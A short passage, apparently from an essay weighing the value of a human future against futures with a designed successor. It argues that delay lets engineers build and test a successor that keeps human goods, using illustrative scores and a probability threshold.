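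However, the two futures may be comparable. People are also uncertain about p and q, which have definite values for any particular plan even if w does not. A delay gives engineers time to design other successors. The successor that kept human goods scored 11 and 20, so it ranked ahead of the human future on every weighting. If engineers could build it, people would no longer have to choose between two unranked futures. They would still need to test it first, because it stays ahead on every weighting only if its chance of being valueless is below about 0.23.
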